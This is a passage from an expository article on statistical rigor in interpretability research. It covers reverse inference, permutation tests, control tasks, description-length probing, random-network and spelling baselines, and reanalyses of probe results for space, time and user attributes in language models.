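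| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The likelihood ratio is 19.1 divided by 8.5, or about 2.3. By a common convention, any ratio between 1 and 3 counts as weak evidence. If a researcher initially gave a task an even chance of involving language, activity in the region should raise that to 69%. A researcher who started at 20% would reach only 36%. Finding no activity is even less informative, and would lower an even chance only to 47%, because most of the language comparisons didn't report activity there either.

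Poldrack found that the ratio depended heavily on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The structure researchers often call Broca's area is about as large as a 28-millimetre cube. His estimates are also limited because the database sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "attention", which may not match the brain's own divisions, and he did not settle how much the selection of studies had biased them.

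Poldrack later remarked that base rates of activation had been hard to obtain until recently. They are easier to obtain for language models, because a researcher with an SAE can run the model on millions of passages and count how often a feature is active with and without the concept in question. The choice of passages still matters a great deal. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that seemed to respond to reasoning, then inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became active. Activity in such a feature may distinguish reasoning from ordinary prose, in which those words are rare, but it's much weaker evidence that a passage contains reasoning rather than just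 the words.

Poldrack defended reverse inference as a way of finding hypotheses to test, but some neuroscientists took him to have shown that it is worthless. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls that view unwarranted, while accepting that particular inferences have failed. For example, researchers used to read activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, until they learned that effort without conflict activates the same region.

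Anthropic used a readout in this way in 2026, after an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site, a tool that produces written explanations of the model's internal state suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this up and found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The readout led the researchers to these data, which were much better evidence than the readout itself.

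### When the true explanation isn't on the list

In a companion article to Poldrack's, Henson (2006) recommended a different use of brain scans, which he called forward inference. Researchers find an experiment for which two theories predict different patterns of brain activity, then see which pattern appears. This avoids inferring a mental process directly from activity in a brain region. But as *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* notes, both theories may be wrong.

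Philosophers have raised this worry more generally. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that the best explanation on a list may only be the best of a bad lot, since the list may not include the true one. In 2006 Kyle Stanford argued from history that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, only for a later generation to replace it with one that none of them had considered. Interpretability is a young field, so its researchers have probably overlooked many explanations too.

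The objection affects any statement about how probable the claim is overall, but not the likelihood ratio between two listed hypotheses, which depends only on those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes a "catch-all" hypothesis that covers every hypothesis not on the list. For example, a doctor's list of possible causes might end with "some unknown disease". When researchers discover a new disease, it moves from the catch-all to its own entry.

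Nobody can calculate how probable a benchmark score of 90% is under "something we haven't thought of", so we have to judge how much probability to set aside for that possibility. Suppose that, after the result, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the claim over all its listed rivals together. If the list were complete, the claim would be 95% probable. If there is still a 20% chance that the truth is missing from the list, the claim is 76% probable (95% of the remaining 80%).

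A good check can also exclude explanations that nobody has thought of. Newly written benchmark questions count against every explanation that depends on the model having been trained on the old ones, whether they appeared in a textbook, in translation, or in a forum post that listed the answers. Shuffling the answer options counts against every explanation that depends on their position.

The objection has little force against the claim that a model answers about 84% of questions of a certain kind correctly, because the experimenters can test it by sampling more of those questions. It is more serious for a claim about the model's mechanism. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that several distinct features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which of them, if any, is the real cause. Like Stanford's historical examples, claims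 about mechanisms in a network are theories about hidden causes.

### When a failed prediction has more than one possible culprit

The likelihood of a result under a claim usually depends on further assumptions. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need other assumptions, such as ones about their instruments, to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions or the hypothesis itself is false, but physicists can't tell which from logic alone.

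Suppose a researcher claims that a certain attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block, supplies the name of the city in sentences about landmarks. She removes the head, expecting the model to get the city wrong, but it still answers "Seattle". Her claim may be false, or she may have been wrong to assume that nothing else in the network would make up for the loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which later components partly compensated for removed attention heads, by an amount that varied across inputs.

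They compare this with research on zebra finches. When experimenters briefly silence one of the brain regions involved in song, the bird immediately sings worse. When they destroy the region permanently, the bird sings worse at first and then recovers. An experimenter who saw only the recovered birds might have concluded that the region had no role in singing, while one who only silenced it briefly might have concluded that the bird couldn't sing without it. Brief silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the immediate effect isn't a reliable measure of the region's own role.

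Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in the claim and in the assumption behind it. Suppose the researcher was 80% confident in her claim about the attention head and, independently, 60% confident that no other component would compensate. Suppose also that the prediction could not have failed if both were true, and was equally likely to fail in every other case. After the failure, her confidence in the claim should fall from 80% to 62%, and her confidence in the assumption should fall further, from 60% to 23%, because she was less sure of it to begin with. If earlier tests had already made her 95% confident that nothing would compensate, the same failure should have reduced her confidence in the claim to 17%.

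For a failed prediction to count against a claim, researchers should therefore test the assumptions separately, preferably beforehand. In an ablation study, they can first remove a component whose role is already well established and check that the method detects the loss. Hu and colleagues also recommend making the claim's predictions more detailed, including which later quantities should change, which should stay roughly the same, and where and when the effect should appear. A claim that makes several such predictions is harder to defend by adjusting one assumption.

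When a researcher blames an assumption for an unexpected result, that explanation usually leads to further predictions, so she can test it instead of blaming an assumption every time. If another component compensated for the missing attention head, that component's output should change when she removes the head, and she can measure whether it does. If no later component changes in a way that could supply the city, compensation doesn't explain why the model still answered "Seattle".

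## Rule out chance and the probe's own learning

Two possible explanations of a good probe score don't depend on anything the model has learned. The score may be noise that someone found by searching, or the probe may have learned the task from its labels. Both are easy to check, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Noise found by searching

Suppose a researcher fits a probe at five token positions in each of a model's 32 layers, 160 in all, but the activations contain nothing about the property she is looking for. Each probe then has a 50% chance of being right on each of her 200 held-out statements. Any one probe would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, but the best of the 160 would average about 59% if their errors were independent. A single probe would have less than a 1% chance of scoring that high, so she could mistake the best score for a modest but real finding.

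The easiest protection is to fit the probes on a training set of statements, pick the best layer and position on a validation set, and report the score of only that probe on a test set that wasn't used in either step. If the probe's validation score was a fluke, its test score will fall back to about 50%. The test set works only once, because a researcher who sees the score, tries another token position and tests again is using the test set to choose the probe.

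A permutation test shows how high a score her procedure gives when there is nothing to find. She shuffles the labels among the statements, refits the probe, records its score, and repeats this many times. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues give the standard formula for the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

B is the number of shuffles. If four of 999 shuffled scores match or beat the real one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero.

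To allow for the search, she has to repeat it after each shuffle, refitting all 160 probes and keeping only the best score. She then compares her best real score with the best scores from the 999 shuffles. This accounts for probes on neighbouring layers making many of the same mistakes. The Bonferroni correction is simpler and divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each probe would need a p-value no higher than 0.05/160, or about 0.0003. That is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, and she would need at least 3,199 shuffles to get a p-value that low.

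Searches over SAE features are larger still. With 65,536 features and a 5% threshold, about 3,300 would pass by chance. A researcher who wants a list of promising features can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, which limits the expected share of false findings on the list, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false finding.

When the property is a quantity, researchers can shuffle its values and compare the probe's error on the real data with the error on the shuffled data. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffled the values ten times and reported one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the average error on shuffled data. If the average error in placing cities were 400 kilometres on the real data and 1,600 on the shuffled data, the result would be 0.75.

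Comparing a probe with a shuffled-label version can make the probe look better than it is if the shuffle also removes a simpler pattern. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. Shuffling all the labels would remove this pattern too, so the probe would easily beat the shuffled version. The experimenters therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

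Passing a permutation test shows that the activations and the labels are related, but not that the model itself distinguishes nouns from other words, because a probe that had memorised which words are nouns would also pass.

### Control tasks

A probe can memorise labels because words recur. If "dog" appears fifty times in the training sentences with the label "noun", the probe can learn to recognise "dog" in the activations and output "noun". Testing on held-out sentences doesn't expose this, because most of their words also appeared in training.

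Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do through its own learning by giving it labels that no model could have learned. They probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how common the tags really are, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence.

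They fitted the same type of probe to the same activations twice, once with the real tags and once with the arbitrary ones. ELMo's training can't have taught it the arbitrary tags, but a probe can learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that were missing from the training sentences, which puts a ceiling on its control score. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

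selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improves accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point and on the arbitrary ones by more than 21 points. The small gain on the real tags may therefore come from the probe's extra capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real tags but lowers it by 12 points on the arbitrary ones. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off parts of them during training, didn't help. The large probe's selectivity went from 4.5 to 4.1 with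 a moderate amount of dropout.

Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A probe with one large hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on its control, so its selectivity was negative. But even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, the most accurate one had two hidden layers. The simplest probes may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so always choosing the most selective probe could miss it.

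Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. We would expect high accuracy either way. High selectivity doesn't prove that the representation genuinely encodes the property, although Barez and colleagues take it to indicate this. For example, English words ending in "-ly" are often adverbs, and ELMo builds its word vectors from letters. A probe that picked up only on word endings would do much better on real tags than on arbitrary ones, and would count as selective, even if ELMo had learned no grammar. Ruling this out requires comparing the probe's accuracy with how well the tags can be predicted from the text alone.

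Selectivity can change how we compare layers. A linear probe gets 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that receives ELMo's word vectors, so the second layer barely beats the untrained network. But its selectivity is 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on something ELMo learned. Hewitt adds in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that this only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

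One weakness of the method is that control accuracy depends on the network's activations as well as the probe. The same linear probe gets about 76% on the untrained network and 65% on ELMo's second layer. A probe can memorise a word's tag only if the activations make the word easy to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

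### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of restraining probes. They define what activations R tell us about a label T as the mutual information between them:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label for someone who knows nothing about the word, and H(T | R) is the number still needed once they have the activation. For English parts of speech in BERT, the paper estimates these at 3.61 and 0.23 bits. Apart from sampling error, a probe can only overestimate H(T | R), because an imperfect probe leaves some uncertainty that a better one would remove. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however large the probe is. The paper argues that, on this definition, there is no difference between a representation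 that encodes the structure and a probe that learned the task. It also argues against penalising memorisation, which is a large part of how people learn words.

This argument has an awkward consequence, proved in the same paper. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence, so the activations contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. We know this before running any experiment, so no experiment could refute the claim that the information is present in this sense.

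A probe's result depends partly on how easily the probe can extract the information. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a fixed vector for the word. But when Pimentel and colleagues compared the two in eleven languages, their probe extracted more information from BERT in only five. In Basque, it extracted 0.06 bits less from BERT, because it had limited training data and learned more easily from the fixed vectors. They conclude that researchers should focus on ease of extraction, though they don't offer a way to measure it.

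I think most people who cite a probe score want to know whether the model has put the information into a convenient form. The probe's size and the amount of data used to train it are therefore part of the claim.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that accounts for how hard it is to extract information from a model's activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relationship with the labels, she can use it to send a shorter message.

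In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help. With 45 possible tags, each one costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. She and Bob then fit identical probes to those labels. The probe gives a probability to every possible tag for the next batch, and Alice uses these probabilities to encode the true tags. A tag that the probe gave a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a tag it gave 0.99 costs about a seventieth of a bit. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. The total length is

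L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe fitted on the first i batches gives to the true labels in the next one. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples makes the message short. One that has to memorise thousands of words pays for its early mistakes, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

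Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for arbitrary ones, but the code for the arbitrary tags was more than five times as long, at 515 kilobits compared with 96. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the arbitrary tags again took the longer code, at 302 kilobits compared with 173.

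The other version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe as well as the labels, and removes units that take more bits to send than they save. A probe that began with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones. The two codes gave similar results, and both were more stable than accuracy, which could rank ELMo's two layers in either order depending on the random seed.

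Description length answers much of the objection to selectivity, because researchers don't have to weaken the probe to see a difference. It still depends on the type of probe, and it doesn't settle which layer is better. The first layer has the shorter code, at 96 kilobits against 115, but the second has higher selectivity. If words are easier to recognise in the first layer, as Hewitt and Liang suspect, that could also shorten its code.

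### Networks with random weights

A control task probes the same model with different labels. Researchers can also keep the original labels and probe a model of the same design with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, but its activations still contain a good deal of information about its input.

Voita and Titov did this with ELMo, keeping its trained word vectors and randomising everything above them. A part-of-speech probe got 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% on the random network and 97.8% on the first layer of the trained one. About two-thirds of the improvement over the word vectors therefore didn't require training the layers above them. A random network still mixes information from neighbouring words into each activation, which helps a probe tell a noun from a verb. The trained network had a clearer advantage in identifying semantic roles, such as who did something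 and to whom, with 91.9% compared with 84.4% for the random network.

If the random network keeps the trained word vectors, comparing it with the trained model measures only what the model learned in its later layers. If all the weights are random, the comparison also measures what the model learned in its word vectors.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. Méloux and colleagues use the same p-value formula as before, but with scores from random networks instead of shuffled labels, to screen out false discoveries like those from their random BERT. They tried the test on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each.

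The sentiment task used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, which already contained some geographical information. By the last layers, probes on the trained model did much better than probes on these random networks.

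BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all of them, and one lucky random network is enough to make it fail. The later layers did show a growing advantage, which a larger test might have confirmed. The small number of random networks also weakens the positive results, because with a Bonferroni correction for BERT's twelve layers, no layer could pass without at least 239 random networks.

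Méloux and colleagues call correcting such artefacts "a very low bar". If a probe does better on a trained model than on random networks, training made a difference to the activations, but almost anything the model learned could be responsible. A misuse probe that responds to swearing would pass this test, because models learn about swear words in training. So would a probe for information that no later layer uses. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to test their explanations against meaningful alternatives. For sentiment, researchers could train a network of the same design on text with the words scrambled. If a probe did just as well on that network, the result wouldn't support a claim that the original model had understood phrases like "not good".

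### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

An SAE doesn't learn from labels, so a control task with arbitrary labels applies only once someone adds a probe. The random-network comparison still works. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models.

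Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE with a common automated method. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation, such as "words related to economic development". It then gets new passages with certain words marked, and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those words. If the explanation is good, the AUROC of these judgements will be high.

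In the smallest models, features from randomised networks scored noticeably worse than those from trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. For the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. A further control showed that the method could give a bad score. When the experimenters fed the trained model random noise in place of word vectors, with new noise for every occurrence of a word, the explanations did little better than chance.

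Random networks can produce explainable features because each word still has its own vector, even if that vector is meaningless. An SAE can assign a feature to a single word, which makes the feature easy to explain. One feature from a fully randomised network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its automated explanation was about people or entities with authority. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may make the activations sparser, which would suit an SAE, but they don't establish how much this contributes.

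These results weaken the average score as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. They don't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models, as Heap and colleagues say explicitly. They cite earlier work in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. Features became less tied to particular words in later layers of the trained models, but not of the randomised ones. Only the trained network had features that were active on many different words and still matched their explanations well.

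## Rule out what the input text already gives away

A probe can pass a control task with arbitrary labels just by using cues in the input, such as the "-ly" at the end of many adverbs. In that case, its score isn't evidence that the model computed anything.

Neighbouring words can also give the answer away. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much of a sentence can be recovered from the activation for a single word. They trained small probes to predict a nearby word from that activation, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. On BERT, the probes reached accuracies of up to 62.3% for the next word and 51.2% for the previous word. For words three positions away, the best accuracy was 14.7%, compared with about 6% for BERT's input vectors, which contain no context. A part-of-speech probe could therefore be using information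 about the neighbouring words stored in the activation, much as it could use the sentence itself.

Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis. A baseline with arbitrary labels can't test it. Neither can a comparison with a random network, because the trained network might do better only by preserving the neighbouring words more clearly. They conclude that no baseline then in use could reject the hypothesis.

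### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Everything in an activation comes from the input, so the input will always be a possible explanation of a probe's score. But researchers can measure how high a score they would get from a simple reading of the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a scale with two reference points. The researcher names the property T, the full input I, and some simple inputs O that form part of I or follow from it, such as the spelling of a name. The floor is the best R² that anyone could get from O alone, and the ceiling is the best R² from I:

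floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the property across all the examples, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains for someone who knows O. The difference between the ceiling and the floor is the headroom. A probe's place within it is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A network computes its activations from the input, so no probe can score above the ceiling except through sampling error. A probe will score below the floor if the activations have lost some of what was in O, or if the probe can't extract it. A score at or below the floor isn't evidence that the activations contain anything beyond O.

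Garg applied this scale to scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The probes predicted how precisely the data measure a gene's activity, which depends partly on how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. In one dataset, this sequencing depth alone gave a floor of 0.60, and the probe scored 0.81. In another, the floor was 0.13 and the probe scored 0.57. The ceiling was 0.97 in both, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% in the first dataset and 52% in the second, even though the raw scores were much further apart.

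### When the headroom shrinks

Suppose the property depends on O and on a hidden quantity Z, which the model has to infer from the rest of the input, X. The headroom can then vanish in two ways. If the property barely depends on Z, the simple inputs predict it almost as well as the full input does, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If X reveals little about Z, even a perfect reader of the full input can't do much better than O, and the ceiling falls towards the floor, which is weak identification. Garg proves a bound for each:

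headroom ≤ E[L² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

L is the fastest rate at which the property can change with Z, and M is the largest change in the property that Z can produce. MI(X; Z | O) is the information that X provides about Z for someone who already knows O.

Garg tested this with small transformers that perform meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several studies of the same question. Each example contained 32 simulated studies, each reporting an effect xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², the variance due to its limited sample. The true effects varied from study to study, with a variance τ² that the transformer never received. To estimate the overall effect well, the transformer had to infer τ² from the scatter of the results, because the ideal weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The probe predicted the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The simple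 inputs were the sampling variances, and the full input added the reported effects. Because the data were simulated, Garg could compute the floor and ceiling by numerical integration.

| | Floor | Ceiling | Probe score | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data like those in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

On the noisier studies, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the largest transformer's error in estimating the effect rose twelvefold. The ceiling fell by even more than the score, mostly because noisy studies contain so little information about τ². The share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose slightly, by less than the variation between training runs. Without the ceiling, a reader would probably conclude from the lower score and larger error that the transformer's representation had broken down.

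The stable U applies only to the quantity that the probe predicted, so the transformer may still have become worse at something else. Its error rose from 3% above that of a reference method that knows τ² to about twice that method's error. Some of this gap was unavoidable, because the transformer had to infer τ² from poorer data, but Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ².

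### Conditional probing

An older way to account for simple inputs is to probe them separately and subtract their score from the layer's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Conditional probing* how this can mislead. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a fixed vector for each word predicts part of speech well. A layer that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "record" (noun or verb), would score far below the fixed vectors. Its result after subtraction would be negative, even though it had solved all the difficult cases.

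They instead give the probe the baseline B and the activation φ(X) together, and subtract the score of a probe that gets the baseline and a row of zeros:

gain = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The score now measures what the activation adds to the baseline, with no penalty for omitting what the baseline already supplies. With separate probes, ELMo's first layer provided 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the word vectors did, and its second layer provided 0.16 bits more. When the probes also received the word vectors, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The first layer was still ahead, but half of its original lead had come from preserving information that was already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the deeper layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word vectors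 faded.

Conditional probing doesn't estimate the largest gain possible, so a smaller gain could come from either a worse representation or poorer data. In the meta-analysis experiment, the gain from adding the activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the noisier studies. When Garg divided each gain by the most a linear probe could have gained, the result was 0.95 both times.

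### Place names

In a 2024 study, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict a place's location from Llama-2's activations at the end of the place's name. They did the same for dates, using the names of historical figures, the titles of creative works, and news headlines. They took the probes' high scores as evidence that the model represents space and time.

Some of this is predictable from spelling. A place whose name ends in "-shire" is probably in England, and some of the names included the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". To set a baseline, Garg counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name and fitted several kinds of predictor to the counts, without using a language model. The table compares the best of these predictors with the published probes.

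| Names | Spelling floor (R²) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Headroom recovered (7B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | none, 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46%, 58% |
| Entertainment titles | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75%, 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21%, 54% |

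For places in the world and in the United States, the probes recover 63% to 77% of the headroom, so the activations contain a good deal of information about location that the probes couldn't have learned from spelling. The smaller model's probes score 0.79 on both historical figures and entertainment titles, but the score is much better evidence for the titles because spelling predicts little about them.

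These percentages are approximate. Locating a place from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply, so Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, the highest possible value. If the true ceiling is lower, the probes recovered more of the headroom than the table shows. But a better spelling-based predictor would raise the floor, which would reduce the percentages.

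In New York City, place names often include a borough or a number, and spelling alone gives a score of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The larger model's score of 0.36 is within this interval, and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, since the largest did best. That model could just as well have done best because it used borough names and numbers better. In Gurnee and Tegmark's own test, probes located places in boroughs missing from the training data only slightly better than chance.

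The New York scores don't rule out a map either. The floor came from the best of several predictors, including decision trees and a small neural network, while the published probes were linear and used a single activation. That activation could have lost part of the spelling and still contain something about the city's layout. Conditional probing would be a fairer test because it gives the probe the character counts as well as the activation, so spelling missing from the activation wouldn't lower the probe's score.

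### The choice of floor

A spelling baseline is a low standard for a claim about world models. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used the same data but took static word embeddings as the baseline. These give each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. Texts about places in the same region share vocabulary about language, culture and weather, so the places' names may get similar vectors without any model reading the names in context.

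Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for location and 0.42 to 0.57 for a historical figure's year of death, well below the Llama-2 probes. Two places that share a name get the same average, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. On the names that had such a vector, these matched Pythia-2.8B for location and Llama-2-7B for year of death. Most of the transformers' advantage on these data was in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Every method did poorly at ordering places within a country or people within a century.

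Unlike spelling, these article vectors contain knowledge from outside the input, and someone could fairly reply that they represent geography too. Whether they belong in the floor depends on the claim. Spelling is the right floor for the claim that the activations contain more than the letters of a name. The claim that the model has built a map, and not just learned which words go with which places, requires the activations to score higher than the article vectors, and on this evidence the probe scores don't support it.

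The choice of floor can therefore decide the result. In Garg's reanalysis of probes for the board game Othello, for instance, the same score was above or below the floor depending on which facts about the moves counted as simple inputs. Garg recommends choosing O, I and T before looking at any probe scores and, if no choice of O is obvious, reporting a series of increasingly rich floors. Comparing a score with any of these floors does not test whether the model uses the information.

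### User attributes

A chatbot that guesses a user's age or income from the conversation might treat people differently, so it matters whether models make such guesses internally. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes' accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.98 on activations taken after a prompt that asked the model about the user.

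Garg trained text classifiers on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences. The classifiers' accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.98, and those four probe scores all fell within the matching classifier's 95% confidence interval. For education, the classifier scored 0.97 and the probe 0.96. Classifiers given only the user's side of the conversation did about as well.

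U doesn't help when the classifier is already this accurate, so comparing the raw accuracies is more informative. The gender probe's U of 0.27 means it is about two points more accurate than the classifier, out of a possible eight, and the education probe's U of −0.24 means it is about one point less accurate.

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations by playing users with known attributes, so the text was full of clues to those attributes. Some of the clues came from the style of the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

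An internal model of the user would infer someone's age from what they write, so a high score from the text alone doesn't count against such a model. But the probes would have scored about as well if the activations had preserved only the wording, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the scores neither establish nor exclude a user model. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need conversations in which word counts don't reveal the attribute. Some datasets for truth probes have the same defect, since the wording alone can reveal which of their statements about numbers are true.

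### Formats that match the labels

Researchers who compare kinds of reasoning usually take each kind from a different benchmark. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately with Qwen3-14B in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They used 250 logic questions for deduction, 250 science questions for induction, and 250 questions about which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations for abduction (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

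Sahoo and colleagues then used each item's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response to predict the activations, subtracted the predictions, and probed what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the original score came entirely from format.

The fall to chance shows that the 100% score could reflect either reasoning or format, but it doesn't show that format was responsible. All the deductive items came from one benchmark, all the inductive items from another, and all the abductive items from a third, so the source and the label were the same variable. Subtracting whatever the source predicts therefore makes the average activation almost identical for the three types of reasoning, so a linear probe can't distinguish them. This would happen even if the model had a separate mechanism for deduction.

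Sahoo and colleagues have some separate evidence for their view. When they tried to steer the model from one type of reasoning to another, 5 of 20 random directions worked at least as well as the direction that separated the types. They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each type, and it matched the intended type only 42.5% of the time. Both results suggest that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks, though similarity to a short description is a crude measure of reasoning.

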